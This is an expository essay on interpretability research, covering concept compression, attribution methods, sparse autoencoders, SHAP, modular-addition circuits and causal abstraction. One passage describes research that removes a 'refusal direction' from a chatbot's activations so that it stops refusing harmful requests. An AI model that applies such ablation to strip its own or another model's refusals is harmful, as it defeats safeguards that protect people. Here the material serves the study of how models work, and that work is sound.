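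Checking every input quickly becomes impossible. A black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible values, or about 10³⁰. (The paper wrongly says that this exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is far larger.) Barbiero and colleagues therefore compress the input X into a few concepts C that keep almost all its information about the output, so that I(Y;C) ≈ I(Y;X). The encoder-decoder score imposes the same requirement by penalising lost bits. With ten yes-or-no concepts, the user has at most 1,024 combinations to check.

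The concepts can be mislabelled even when agreement is perfect. In another of the paper's examples, a model's concept labelled with the Latin for "one" is active for zeros, and the concept labelled "none" is active for ones. A translation that swaps the two still gives the right parity, so checking agreement does not expose the reversed labels. Barbiero and colleagues say that choosing the right translation requires more information, such as a test that matches the model's concepts to human ones.

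They also want users to understand the model's parameters and the form of its calculation. A user who understands a weighted sum in this way could predict the original model's outputs and also the outputs after changing a weight. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) say explicitly in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* that the ability to predict a model's output is essential "but not enough". They also require the model to discard irrelevant information, use concepts with the same meanings as the user's, and have a form the user can reason about. For instance, a user who can reason only in linear terms needs a linear model.

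*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) objects that this framework does not explain how violating one of its requirements would make an existing method fail. It also warns of a streetlight effect, in which researchers search only where it is easy to look. A network may rely on structure that matches no human concept, and researchers who accept only human concepts could miss that structure even when it changes the outputs.

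### Whether a shared technique means a shared problem

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare methods that assign credit for a model's output. Feature attribution gives credit to parts of the input, data attribution to training examples, and component attribution to internal parts such as neurons. Different research communities developed these methods, but they rely on the same three techniques:

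| Technique | Credit to inputs | Credit to training examples | Credit to components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Remove late payments from the application. | Remove a past borrower and retrain the model. | Change a neuron's activation. |
| Gradients | Calculate how the output responds to small changes in each input. | Compare the parameter changes that a past borrower and the new applicant would each call for. | Estimate the effect of changing an activation without a separate run for each one. |
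| Linear approximation | Fit a weighted sum over inputs. | Fit a weighted sum over training examples. | Fit a weighted sum over components. |

The overlap is useful in practice. All three kinds of attribution take a lot of computation for large models and can give different results in different runs, so an improvement to one may help the others. However, the three techniques do not cover everything, and Zhang and colleagues list sparse autoencoders among the exceptions.

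A shared technique does not show that the problems are the same. The program x₁ AND x₂ responds to input changes exactly as NOT (NOT x₁ OR NOT x₂) does, but only the second contains an OR step that a researcher could disable. Component attribution can therefore distinguish programs that feature attribution cannot. Likewise, the datasets in Anscombe's quartet produce nearly the same regression line, but the influence of individual points on that line differs greatly between datasets.

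Zhang and colleagues say that the three kinds of attribution provide complementary information, and that methods of all three kinds compute gradients "for different purposes with different objectives". For example, feature attribution might not show that a model relies on sensitive inputs, while component attribution uncovers neurons that encode biased patterns.

Han and colleagues showed that eight feature-attribution methods all approximate the model near a chosen input, and differ only in how they define "near" and measure error. Zhang and colleagues later hypothesised that data and component attribution also approximate functions, but over training examples and model components instead of inputs. If they are right, all three kinds of attribution have the same mathematical form but approximate different things.

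### Which conditions each view accepts

The equivalence argument requires both tasks to use the same data, allow the same features and ways of using them, and explain only outputs. None of these authors discusses the three conditions together, so the placements below are inferences from their definitions.

| View | Same data | Same features and rules allowed | Only outputs to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
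| Leblanc | No. Interpretability concerns the model alone. | Partly. Features must be meaningful, but people differ in what they can follow. | No. People must also understand the role of each parameter. |
| Garouani and colleagues | Not addressed. | No. Engineers and users need different things. | No. Interpretability also covers how the model decides. |
| Räz | Optional. | Not in general. It depends on the audience and the question. | Only for questions about ŷ or F. |
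| Barbiero and colleagues (2025) | Only for partial interpretability. Full interpretability covers every possible input. | Yes, for a given user and translation. | Yes in the basic definition, but no once users must understand the parameters. |
| Zhang and colleagues | No. The methods vary inputs, training sets or components. | No. Each kind of attribution gives credit to different things. | Yes. All three explain outputs. |

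The basic definition in *Foundations of Interpretable Models* comes closest to the one-problem view. Suppose the bank chooses one user, one translation and its actual applicants as the population. If the user can predict the model's decisions from the translated applications, the explanation succeeds and the model counts as interpretable to that user, at least for those applicants. But a user can pass this test and still be wrong about what the model's internal concepts stand for, as with the reversed Latin labels.

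## Do the data fix the features?

The best account of the AND model can need two features when the model's inputs vary independently, but only one when they always match. The one-problem view predicts this kind of change for every model, because it defines features relative to a population. The change looks like a mistake to someone who holds the distinct-goals view, because the program x₁ AND x₂ reads both inputs whatever the data, so new data should not change the list of features it uses.

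Nobody has the correct list of features for a large neural network, so researchers have instead trained sparse autoencoders on different data, with different random seeds, and on untrained networks. The features vary with both the data and the seed, and they appear even in untrained networks. Only the variation with the data fits easily with the one-problem view.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

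*Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (Chughtai and Bushnaq, 2025) argues that decomposing a layer's activations in isolation will probably find features of the activations, not features of the model. Features of the activations explain the statistical patterns in a layer. One way to look for them is to describe the activations in as few bits as possible. Features of the model are the variables that its own computations use. To find those, Chughtai and Bushnaq would draw a graph of the whole network showing which features help compute which others, and choose the features that make the graph simplest.

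A network's activations can contain patterns that the network doesn't use, because they inherit them from the data. Chughtai and Bushnaq imagine a model that receives two numbers, x and y, and treats them as unrelated. In the data, every pair lies on a complicated curve. A researcher who studied the activations might find the curve and think it meaningful, although no step of the model depends on it.

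Likewise, the dictionary with the shortest description for the loan network can gain an entry for late payments combined with high debt just because more applicants have both. If the network's later layers use the two separately, that entry describes the applicants and not the network.

A network can also produce patterns it never uses. Suppose ten units together approximate x², and later layers use only one weighted combination of the ten. The activations alone don't identify that combination, so a decomposition of them will probably return other directions. That information is in the weights that connect the units to the next layer.

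Chughtai and Bushnaq therefore want methods that also use a network's weights, or its activations and gradients at several layers. They doubt that any public method handles all their examples. They agreed with a reader who pointed out that an autoencoder trained on two layers at once would still pick up the unused curve if the network merely rotated it between the layers.

Other readers defended the study of activations:

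- Researchers can change a candidate feature and see whether the outputs change. This helps to expose patterns that the network ignores. But a direction that is only close to the one the network uses would also change the outputs, so the test cannot show that a researcher has found exactly the right direction.
- Knowing that a network represents "red" and "square" is useful even if the dictionary lists them together as "red square". One of the two authors replied that individual neurons also contain the right information in the wrong arrangement, and that working out the arrangement is the whole job.
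- Weights alone do not show what a network's variables refer to. Someone who knows every weight of a classifier that separates A from B cannot say whether it is safe without knowing what A and B are, and the same weights might be safe for one population and unsafe for another.

The last reply helps the one-problem view most, because it gives people who care about the model itself a reason to specify its data. But it doesn't show that the data determine which variables the model computes. Chughtai and Bushnaq think a model "surely has some ground truth set of features" whatever data researchers use to study it. Williams and colleagues would dispute this, because they reject the idea of one true decomposition.

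The encoder-decoder score largely avoids the problem of unused patterns, because an account's score depends on the model's outputs. Once an account includes the properties that determine those outputs, adding an unused pattern only makes it longer. Chughtai and Bushnaq's argument is therefore a stronger objection to methods that compress activations than to the reconstructed argument for equivalence. But the score can miss something the model does use, such as x₂ when the AND model's inputs always match.

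### When the data change

Early evidence that interpretations depend on data came from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, collected the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in its final layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described events and began with a date. Those from online novels included descriptions of characters taking a document out of a briefcase and a business card out of a pocket.

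To find out how common this was, the researchers showed annotators sets of ten sentences, each set drawn from one of four collections. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets selected by a neuron's activation, but in only 14% of randomly chosen sets. However, the patterns for the same neuron differed between collections, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

Annotators also found patterns for 82% of random directions, about the same share as for neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by the way BERT places similar sentences close together. The sentences furthest along any direction are likely to be neighbours, and therefore similar, even if the direction represents nothing. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of activation space, so the neighbours at the far end of a direction differ between collections.

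The researchers did find some directions with a more general meaning. They sorted sentences into five groups by how strongly they activated a neuron, and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from group to group. Within any single collection of sentences, this happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% by chance. It happened in all four collections for 1.9% of pairs, a small share but far more than chance would produce in all four.

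This experiment shows that descriptions of a neuron can depend on the data. It doesn't show that the neuron's role in BERT changed, because the researchers looked only at the sentences that activated it most and didn't test its effect on any output. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) suggests that the illusion may be less of a problem for neurons that predict one particular next word, and when researchers use varied text. It could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations all came from one kind of text.

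With sparse autoencoders, the dictionary itself can change, along with people's descriptions of it. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane and colleagues (2024) studied how a small chatbot, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, refuses harmful requests. Earlier researchers had found that a single direction in a chatbot's activations largely controls refusal. Subtracting the average activations for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones gives this direction.

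Kissane and colleagues trained two autoencoders on the same layer of the chatbot. They used the same settings for both (32,768 entries and 400 million tokens), but trained one on web text and the other on conversations with chatbots. They put both kinds of text into the chatbot's usual message format. Each autoencoder captured about 81% of the variance in the activations for its own kind of text and 74% to 75% for the other kind.

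The difference was much larger for refusal. One entry from the chat dictionary approximated the refusal direction better than 32 entries from the web dictionary combined. For each dictionary, the researchers took the entry that best matched refusal, removed its direction from the chatbot's activations, and sent the chatbot 100 harmful requests. Removing the chat entry prevented more refusals than removing the web entry, and slightly more than removing the refusal direction itself. The web entry seemed to respond to mentions of harm in general, including words such as "bomb".

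The researchers suspect that harmful instructions are too rare in web text for a dictionary of limited size to give them their own entry. This fits the one-problem view, since a short account of a population would tend to leave out features that are rarely needed to explain it. But the researchers measured the refusal direction in the chatbot, and removing it changed the chatbot's behaviour, so the web dictionary was missing something that the model used.

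Kissane and colleagues also trained two autoencoders on the base model, the version of Qwen before chat training. The one trained on chat data reconstructed the chatbot's refusal direction better than the autoencoder trained on the chatbot itself with web text. For reconstructing this direction, the choice of text mattered more than the choice between two closely related models.

A useful dictionary entry may also fail to work on new datasets. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested entries that might show whether one of Google's Gemma 2 models recognises that a question is answerable. Simple classifiers trained directly on the model's activations outperformed the entries, so the activations can contain information that no single entry captures well.

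Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that interpretability could help people evaluate models if its claims were falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They cite Kissane's experiment as a case in which a refusal feature found with chat data failed to generalise to web text. But the experiment compared how well two dictionaries captured refusal, and found that web text is poor data for finding it. It did not test whether the chat feature keeps its meaning on web text.

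An imaginary translation model illustrates Lee and colleagues' worry more clearly. It translates an English sentence about a doctor into Spanish and has to choose a grammatical gender. In its training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form could be detecting doctors, which would make the model biased, or men, which would not. No sentence from the training data can distinguish the two, but a sentence about a female doctor or a male teacher might.

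A supporter of the one-problem view could correctly say that the two descriptions are equally good for the training population, just as x₁ and x₂ are equally good when they always match. But that isn't enough for an auditor who has to predict what the model will do when given its first example of a woman doctor. Lee and colleagues therefore require an interpretation to hold for unfamiliar inputs as well as familiar ones.

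### When only the random seed changes

An autoencoder starts training from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed the seed while keeping the network and the data the same. When they trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on part of Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They found similar instability in several layers of three language models, with two datasets and several kinds of autoencoder.

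Autoencoders that penalise the total size of the coefficients were more stable than TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the largest coefficients and set the rest to zero. The difference remained when Paulo and Belrose controlled for how many entries were active.

This result is a problem both for the view that the data determine the features and for the view that autoencoders recover the model's own features. On either view, the same model and data should have produced the same dictionary. Lee and colleagues cite this study as evidence that features depend on the training data, but its main finding is that features differ even when the data are the same.

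Some of the difference Kissane found between the chat and web dictionaries could also be due to the random seed, because the researchers trained only one autoencoder on each dataset for each model. But the gap is large, and the chat data also worked well with the base model, which suggests that chance does not explain all of the difference.

Near-ties in description length could explain some of the variation between seeds. Suppose 10% of applicants have late payments, 10% have high debt, and about 2.5% have both. A dictionary with two separate entries then needs about 0.94 bits per applicant, as does one with a third entry for people who have both problems. Two training runs could end with different dictionaries that both describe the applicants about as briefly as possible. Each dictionary would still have its own explanation of the activations, so the equivalence would hold for each explanation,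 but the applicant and the auditor would have no single answer to share.

The dictionaries are also incomplete, so two runs could recover different parts of what a network uses. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* estimates how much worse a language model's predictions get when an autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the activations of one layer. The best published result Bushnaq knew of came from an autoencoder with 16 million entries that OpenAI had trained on GPT-4. With that reconstruction, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

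Bushnaq also doubts that a network's features have to form a single dictionary. He imagines a language model that represents 1,000 animals in a space of 50 attributes, such as size and furriness. Some of its circuits look up facts about elephants, so they use the elephant direction. Others use the size direction, which also applies to houses and economies.

One can write the same activations as a sum of animal features or as a sum of attribute features. In a dictionary of animals, a circuit that reads size has small connections to all 1,000 animals. In a dictionary of attributes, a circuit that reads "elephant" has connections to all 50 attributes. If a dictionary includes both, adding the two sums gives twice the actual activations. Halving every coefficient corrects the total, but the coefficients then no longer match the variables that the circuits use.

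A reader objected that the attributes are the real units and the animals are only common combinations of them. Bushnaq replied that some circuits read specific animal directions and would be very hard to recognise in terms of attributes. If he is right, researchers could get different dictionaries from the same network without any of them being wrong. They might do better to identify the circuits first and then see which directions each one reads.

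Other work from 2026 examines what stays the same between runs. *Unstable features, reproducible subspaces*, a study cited in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), distinguishes individual features from the spaces they span. For example, one dictionary might contain the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and another (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). The two dictionaries share no entries but span the same plane. Dictionaries that perform equally well need not have the same entries either, according to the subtitle of *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026): "Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility".

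### When the network has learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to language models with random weights. They compared trained Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters to the same models before training, and to versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. As a control, they ran the trained models on noise that had no consistent relation to the words in the text.

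For each autoencoder, they sampled 100 dictionary entries. A large language model read text that activated an entry and wrote a description of it. The model then used the description to judge whether the words marked in other passages had activated the entry. This is a common way to score how interpretable a dictionary is, because tens of thousands of entries are too many to check by hand.

In many settings, the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones, while the control scored near chance. The gap was wider for the smallest models and narrow for the largest. By standard measures, the autoencoders often reconstructed the activations of both kinds of network about equally well.

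The features themselves did differ. In random networks, features tended to respond to one or a few specific words, in both early and late layers. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they stood for more abstract properties. The standard scores did not reflect this difference because a description such as "the word *elephant*" is easy to write and check.

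Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may preserve sparsity that language already has. Most words and topics are absent from any given sentence, so a few active items from a long list can describe it. If a layer's input is a weighted sum of the directions for those few items, x = Σ zᵢdᵢ, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives Wx = Σ zᵢ(Wdᵢ). The directions change, but the same few items are active. In small artificial examples, random networks even seemed to make their inputs sparser.

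Chess may lack this structure. Heap and colleagues cite an earlier study in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained chess-playing networks than in random ones. They point out that a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not correspond to anything sparse in the record of a game.

The random networks show that Chughtai and Bushnaq's worry about inherited patterns applies to real text. If an entry responds to "elephant" in a network that has learned nothing, it reflects something about the text, and a similar entry in a trained network might reflect only that too. Heap and colleagues recommend random networks as a routine baseline and better measures of how abstract the features are, but they do not conclude that autoencoders fail on trained networks. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) adds another reason for caution about these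 scores, finding that choices in the scoring procedure account for most of their variation.

A supporter of the one-problem view could reply that a random network is still a function with inputs and outputs, so it has a best account and therefore features. Heap and colleagues similarly concede that autoencoders may be faithfully describing the simple computation that a random network performs. But many researchers want to use interpretability to find out what training has taught a network. If random networks have features too, a readable dictionary is not enough to show that training taught the network anything.

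### Filling in a missing input

The same disagreement arises for methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs. SHAP and related methods estimate how much an applicant's debt contributed to her rejection by working out what the model would predict without certain entries in her file. Most models need a complete file, so someone has to decide how to fill in the missing entries.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes two common ways to handle missing entries. The marginal method keeps the known entries and takes the missing ones from a reference population, ignoring any relation between the known and missing entries. The conditional method averages the model's predictions over people who share the known entries. In general, the two methods agree only if the inputs are independent of each other.

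If a refusal counts as 1 and an approval as 0, the average prediction among the 100 imaginary applicants is 0.5. The prediction for a refused applicant with late payments and high debt is 0.5 above that average, and this difference is the credit to divide between her two entries. SHAP is based on the Shapley value, which is the average change an entry makes to the prediction when the entries are revealed in every possible order.

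If the debt comes first, the marginal method takes her late-payments entry from a random applicant, so the average stays at 0.5 and debt gets 0. Under the conditional method, the average rises to 0.8 because the model refuses 80% of people with high debt, so debt gets 0.3. If the late payments come first, they determine the decision, and debt gets 0 under both methods. Averaging over the two orders gives debt 0 under the marginal method and 0.15 under the conditional one.

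| Applicants | Marginal credit: late payments | Marginal credit: debt | Conditional credit: late payments | Conditional credit: debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over the four groups | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| The 100 imaginary applicants | 0.50 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Half have both problems, half have neither | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Although the model ignores debt in every row, the conditional method gives debt more credit as the correlation rises, until debt and late payments share the credit equally. Marginal credit also depends on the data, since late payments would get 0.9 if only 10 of the 100 applicants had them. But the marginal method never gives credit to an input that the model ignores.

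But when two inputs always match in the real population, the marginal method runs the model on combinations that nobody has, and the model may behave strangely on them. The conditional method avoids such cases, but researchers have to estimate how each group of inputs depends on the others, which is difficult when there are many inputs.

Sarpong and Commey say that each attribution method depends on assumptions that researchers should report, so asking which of two methods is correct is usually the wrong question. But one method can clearly be better for a particular purpose. An applicant deciding whether to pay off her debt needs the marginal answer, since paying it off would not change the decision. A regulator studying who gets refused may learn more from the conditional answer, because high debt does predict refusal in this population.

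### The cost of finding an explanation

The data also affect how much computation an explanation takes to find. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, study sets of inputs that are enough to justify a decision. A local explanation of this kind is a set S such that other people who share the applicant's values for S would get the same decision with at least a chosen probability δ:

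Pr(f(z) = f(x) | z_S = x_S) ≥ δ, with z drawn from the data distribution.

A global explanation uses one set S for everyone and requires the average of this probability over all applicants to reach δ.

A model refuses an applicant with late payments but low debt. With no inputs in S, a random applicant has a 0.5 probability of getting the same decision. Adding debt to S lowers this probability to 0.2, because the model refuses only 20% of people with low debt. But adding debt raises the average probability over all applicants from 0.5 to 0.68. Bassan and colleagues prove that this global average never falls when S grows, whereas the local probability for a single applicant can rise or fall.

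This makes global explanations easier to shorten. One can start with all the inputs and try removing each in turn, leaving it out if the remaining set still reaches δ. Once no single input can be removed, no smaller subset of the remaining inputs reaches δ either. For a local explanation, removing one input might fail while removing two succeeds, so checking inputs one at a time can miss a smaller set.

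Bassan and colleagues warn that the difficulty can vary greatly with the distribution. They prove that if the distribution is a fixed, finite dataset, an algorithm can find a global set with no unnecessary inputs in a reasonable number of steps, even for a neural network. The local version is NP-hard, meaning no efficient general method is known and most computer scientists expect none exists. They also prove that an algorithm can approximate the smallest global set to within a constant factor, but that no such guarantee is possible for the smallest local set.

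These theorems are about sets of inputs and do not show which features a network contains. But they imply that, for this kind of explanation, an auditor's question about all the bank's applicants can be easier to answer than one applicant's question about her own refusal.

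## Does behaviour fix the mechanism?

Someone who correctly describes a model's outputs across a population of inputs can still be wrong about the model in two ways. The model may behave unexpectedly on other inputs, or it may produce the expected outputs by unexpected steps.

AND and OR illustrate the problem of untested inputs:

| x₁ | x₂ | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
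| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the two bits are always equal in the data, nobody can tell from the outputs which of four functions a model computes: AND, OR, "copy x₁" or "copy x₂". If all four combinations of the bits are equally common, AND and OR differ on half of the inputs, and a few tests will usually tell them apart. In general, data that omit m combinations of yes-or-no inputs leave 2ᵐ possible yes-or-no functions. A model with 20 such inputs has 1,048,576 combinations, so a million different tests would still leave 2⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ functions. Most of these are bizarre, and we could reject them by preferring short accounts, but not from the model's outputs alone.

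More testing does not reveal the internal steps, as the earlier example of two programs for AND showed. The same is true of XOR ("exclusive or"), which returns 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. One program can compute it as (x₁ OR x₂) AND NOT (x₁ AND x₂), and another as (x₁ AND NOT x₂) OR (x₂ AND NOT x₁). Both programs give the same output on all four inputs.

These examples only show what is possible. Training might still lead networks with the same behaviour to the same mechanism, and researchers have looked for evidence in networks small enough to study closely.

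### Two ways to add on a circle

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to do modular addition. This is clock arithmetic, in which 10 + 3 = 1 because the count restarts after 12, though in their task it restarted after 59. In the networks they studied most closely, training had arranged the numbers around circles, and they described two algorithms that could use such a circle.

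The Clock algorithm adds angles. On a 12-hour dial, each number is 30° from the next, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The total is 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1.

The Pizza algorithm finds the midpoint between the two numbers' positions. On the same dial, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 60°, as does the midpoint of 0 and 4. The midpoint of 6 and 10 lies at 240°, on the opposite side of the centre but on the same line. All three pairs add up to 4 on the dial. Every other sum has its own line, so the network can find the answer by working out which slice of the disc contains the midpoint.

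A network gives each candidate answer c a score and picks the highest. If w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the two algorithms give these scores:

- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

For the correct answer, the Clock score is always 1, but the Pizza score depends on how far apart the two numbers are. On the 12-hour dial, it is 0.87 for 1 and 3, 0.5 for 0 and 4, and 0 for 5 and 11. The midpoint of 5 and 11 is the centre of the dial, so it lies on every line. Networks can compensate by combining several circles on which the numbers are spaced differently.

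Attention lets a transformer vary how much it draws on each part of its input. Zhong and colleagues compared a network with ordinary attention to one whose attention they had fixed, and both answered perfectly. They then measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how little the correct answer's score depended on the distance between the numbers. The value was 0.85 for the ordinary network, as expected from Clock, and 0.17 for the fixed-attention network, as expected from Pizza. When they isolated single circles in the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula about 75%.

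"The Clock and the Pizza" also reports a sharp transition from one algorithm to the other as the strength of attention varies between these two extremes. Only about a third of its one-layer networks arranged the numbers in clean circles, so other solutions were common.

This example counts less against the one-problem view than the two XOR programs do. The networks choose the same answers but give them different scores, so someone who records the scores can tell the networks apart without looking inside. The encoder-decoder score compares output probabilities, so by that measure the two networks would be different functions.

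Later researchers have disputed whether there are two algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both kinds of network as approximating the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, the theorem implies that the remainders after division by 3 and by 5 are enough to identify any whole number from 0 to 14. Because 59 is prime, a network can't divide it into equal parts, but a group of neurons can respond to roughly every fourth number. Several groups with different spacings can together identify the answer.

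*On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) examines two networks that Zhong and colleagues had released, one of each kind. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues grouped the first-layer neurons by spacing and plotted each group's activity for every pair of numbers. In both networks, two dimensions captured over 99% of the variation, and the points filled a disc, as Pizza predicts, rather than lying on the edge of a circle, as Clock predicts. Both networks also responded most strongly to numbers that were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had considered distinctive of Pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice".

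Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues looked mainly at the geometry of the first layer, whereas Zhong and colleagues had also found a difference in the final scores. Two networks can therefore have the same mechanism when described coarsely and different ones when described in more detail. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues see their result as support for the universality hypothesis, that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits. If the hypothesis is true, someone who knows a network's behaviour, design and training could often guess its mechanism, but not from the behaviour alone.

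### Thousands of explanations for one network

Researchers may also disagree about the mechanism of a single network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. It was small enough for them to list the explanations that meet the usual standards of mechanistic interpretability. They used two common search strategies:

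- Start with the network. Find a circuit, meaning a subset of neurons and connections that gives the right answers when everything else is removed. Then assign each neuron a logic gate, such as AND, that matches its activations.
- Start with an algorithm. Write down a formula for XOR, then look for neurons that behave like its intermediate steps when someone changes their values.

When the researchers started with the network, they found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 valid gate assignments, for a total of 45,543 explanations. When they started with just two formulas, they found 159 error-free ways to match a formula's steps to parts of the network, with at least one for each formula.

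Larger networks had more explanations. As the width of the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 for the network-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first strategy. No network had only one network-first explanation. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. Training on an uneven mix of inputs increased the number of perfect circuits but had no clear effect on how many formulas fit.

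Méloux and colleagues couldn't list every explanation of a more realistic network, but they examined the last few layers of one that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They found 3,209 valid circuits in those layers alone.

These counts overstate the disagreement. In one pair of explanations, the neurons before the output compute P and Q, and the output neuron computes either "NOT P" or "Q AND NOT P". These gates differ only when P and Q are both 0, which none of the network's four possible inputs produces. The problem of untested inputs therefore also arises inside the network. In another case, two formulas use the same neurons and differ only in which of each neuron's two values they call 1.

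Some explanations differ more substantially because they put the same step in different neurons. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring simple explanations was not enough to single one out, and they question whether researchers should reject a completely different explanation just because it uses one more neuron.

They also ask whether an explanation has to be unique. Physicists can describe the same mechanical system using Lagrange's equations or Hamilton's, which give the same predictions from different basic quantities. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network may be satisfied with any explanation that works. But an auditor who asks how the network computes XOR would get thousands of answers, and she could not use the standard tests to decide which to believe.

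### Treating mechanism as behaviour under intervention

A defender of the one-problem view can reply by widening the population of cases. Each case would pair an input with a change to some internal state, and the account would have to predict the resulting output. The mechanism would then be part of the model's behaviour.

Interventions can distinguish the two XOR programs. Setting the result of (x₁ OR x₂) to 0 in the first program makes its output 0 for every input. The second program has no such step, and setting its (x₁ AND NOT x₂) to 0 changes the output only for the input (1, 0). An account that predicts the effects of all such changes has to describe the program's steps.

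The theory of causal abstraction makes this idea precise. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if one can translate the network's internal states into the algorithm's states so that matching interventions have matching effects. Barbiero and colleagues propose a similar test for interpretability, in which translating before or after a calculation must give the same result. Causal abstraction also covers deliberately altered calculations.

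Researchers test for causal abstraction with interchange interventions. Suppose a network receives four shapes and has to say whether two comparisons have the same result: whether the first two shapes match, and whether the last two match. A researcher suspects that it computes the two comparisons separately. She can test this as follows:

1. She picks the "first two match" step of the algorithm and a group of neurons that might carry out that step.
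2. She runs the network on a source input, such as circle, circle, square, triangle, and records the activations of those neurons. In the algorithm, the value of the step is "yes".
3. She picks a base input, such as square, circle, triangle, triangle. The first two shapes differ and the last two match, so the normal answer is "no".
4. She runs the algorithm on the base input but replaces the value of the step with "yes" from the source. Both comparisons are now "yes", so the algorithm answers "yes".
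5. She runs the network on the base input but replaces the activations of the chosen neurons with those from the source. If the neurons carry out the step, the network should also answer "yes".
6. She repeats this for many pairs of inputs. The proportion of cases in which the network and the algorithm agree is the interchange intervention accuracy.

The relevant information may lie along a direction in activation space instead of in particular neurons. In that case, researchers use an alignment map φ to rewrite the activations in new coordinates, replace some of the coordinates with those from the source, and apply the inverse of φ.

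For example, suppose two neurons have activations (3, 4) for the base input and (2, 1) for the source, and the step lies along the direction (0.6, 0.8). The base has a value of 5 along that direction and the source has a value of 2. Replacing 5 with 2 and keeping the perpendicular coordinate fixed changes the base activations to (1.2, 1.6). Distributed alignment search trains φ to make the network agree with the algorithm as often as possible, without changing the network.

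Interventions can also put a network into states that no ordinary input would produce. According to Méloux and colleagues, Makelov and colleagues warned that some interventions might activate dormant pathways, producing an explanation that misrepresents how the network normally works. Wu and colleagues replied, among other arguments, that such an explanation can still help people predict and manipulate the network. Defining the population therefore requires a rule about which interventions to include, as well as which inputs.

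### When the map is too powerful

Choosing the interventions still doesn't settle which alignment maps to allow. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with unrestricted maps, one can align almost any network perfectly with any algorithm for the same task. They make five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a countable set, as texts do.
- Every layer preserves enough information to identify the input.
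- Some state of each layer can produce any given output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network performs the task correctly.

An unrestricted map can work roughly like a huge lookup table. Because the activations identify the input, the map can use them to determine what the algorithm would answer after an intervention, then choose activations that make the network give that answer. The researcher then credits the network with computation that the map performed. Similarly, an encoder that computes a model's output and passes it on can make any account look successful.

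Sutter and colleagues tested how easily researchers could find such maps in practice. On a task like the one with four shapes, they compared linear maps with more flexible nonlinear ones. With linear maps, accuracy fell substantially in the third layer of a trained network, which seemed to show where the network stored the results of its comparisons. The drop disappeared with nonlinear maps, and accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. The most complex map was over 80% accurate even on networks with random weights.

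They also studied language models from the Pythia family. The models had to complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the algorithm used the order of the names to decide who receives it. Only the two larger trained models could do the task. But nonlinear maps achieved 100% accuracy on untrained models of every size, none of which could do it. These results go further than the theorem, which assumes the network can already perform the task.

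The experiments also show limits on what maps can do. One algorithm for the comparison task stayed near 50% accuracy even with nonlinear maps, and further tests suggested that the maps had too little capacity. In the sentence task, accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names that were not in the map's training data. Sutter and colleagues suggest that testing maps on new data could help distinguish real understanding of a network from memorised patterns.

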